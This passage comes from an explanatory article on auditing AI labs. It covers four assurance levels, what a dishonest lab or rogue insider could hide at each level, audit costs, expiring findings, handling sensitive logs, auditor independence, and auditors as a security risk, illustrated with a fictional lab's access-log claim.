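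Customers would also need to know how far to trust each audit, so the paper defines four *AI Assurance Levels*, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, auditors assume less, examine more of the company, and depend less on what it gives them. The last column of this table applies the levels to the fictional lab.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 | What a dishonest lab might still hide |
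|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline | A gateway log that contradicts the server logs |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information about the whole company, and less on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading labs | A cluster or access route that appears in none of the records |
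| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible | A carefully coordinated deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible | Only things too minor to change the conclusion |

Higher levels of assurance take much more work. For an audit like AAL-1, the lab could export its logs and answer questions, and the auditor might need days or a few weeks. For AAL-2, the auditor would want to collect gateway and control plane records directly, interview staff and visit data centres, which could take months. To rule out deception, an auditor would probably need a continuous presence and records that the lab couldn't influence, and nobody can yet estimate well what that would cost.

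If the whole company wanted to deceive the auditor, only an audit at AAL-4 could support the claim that nobody but the twelve gained access. If just one engineer or contractor were hiding something, the company would cooperate, and an auditor at AAL-2 could compare logs that the culprit couldn't change. Most labs and customers probably worry more about a rogue insider than a company-wide conspiracy, so AAL-2 would be valuable even though it can't rule out a conspiracy.

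The depth of METR's employee-level access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although METR examined the pace of research, not access logs.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They suggest combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after major changes. For example, an auditor might find that every login in March had to pass through the gateway. If an engineer opens a second route on 2 April, the finding still holds for March, but a customer can't rely on it for April. Automatic monitoring of the firewall settings could warn the customer the same day.

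### Cost, secrecy and the auditor's own access

RAND warns, in a study of how governments and industry could improve AI security, that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and keep small companies out. This is a serious objection to making SL5 compulsory, because SL5 would require special buildings, isolated networks and chips that don't exist yet. The objection is weak when applied to testing access logs, because matching a few hundred logins to gateway records costs little compared with running an inference cluster, and most of that cost is in the initial setup.

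Another objection is that a full access log would help attackers choose their targets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the lab's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI models could also analyse records that are too sensitive to share directly. For the claim about March, the auditor could run the comparison at the lab and take away only the counts and an explanation of each unmatched entry.

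The customer would then have to trust the auditor, whom the lab usually pays. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to search thoroughly for missing logins. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for other ways to pay auditors and for an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the US.

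Auditors also give attackers a new way into a lab. A firm that audits five labs would know the defences of all five in detail, and a spy might find it easier to bribe one of the firm's junior staff than to break into any of the labs. Under the draft SL5 standard, a visiting auditor without the highest clearance would need an escort at all times in the secure rooms.

To check who reached the machines, the auditor needs to read several logs and see how the lab collected them, but doesn't need a root account or access to the weights. For the test logins, the auditor can choose the machines, routes and times, and one of the twelve engineers can make the connections, so no outsider has to enter production.
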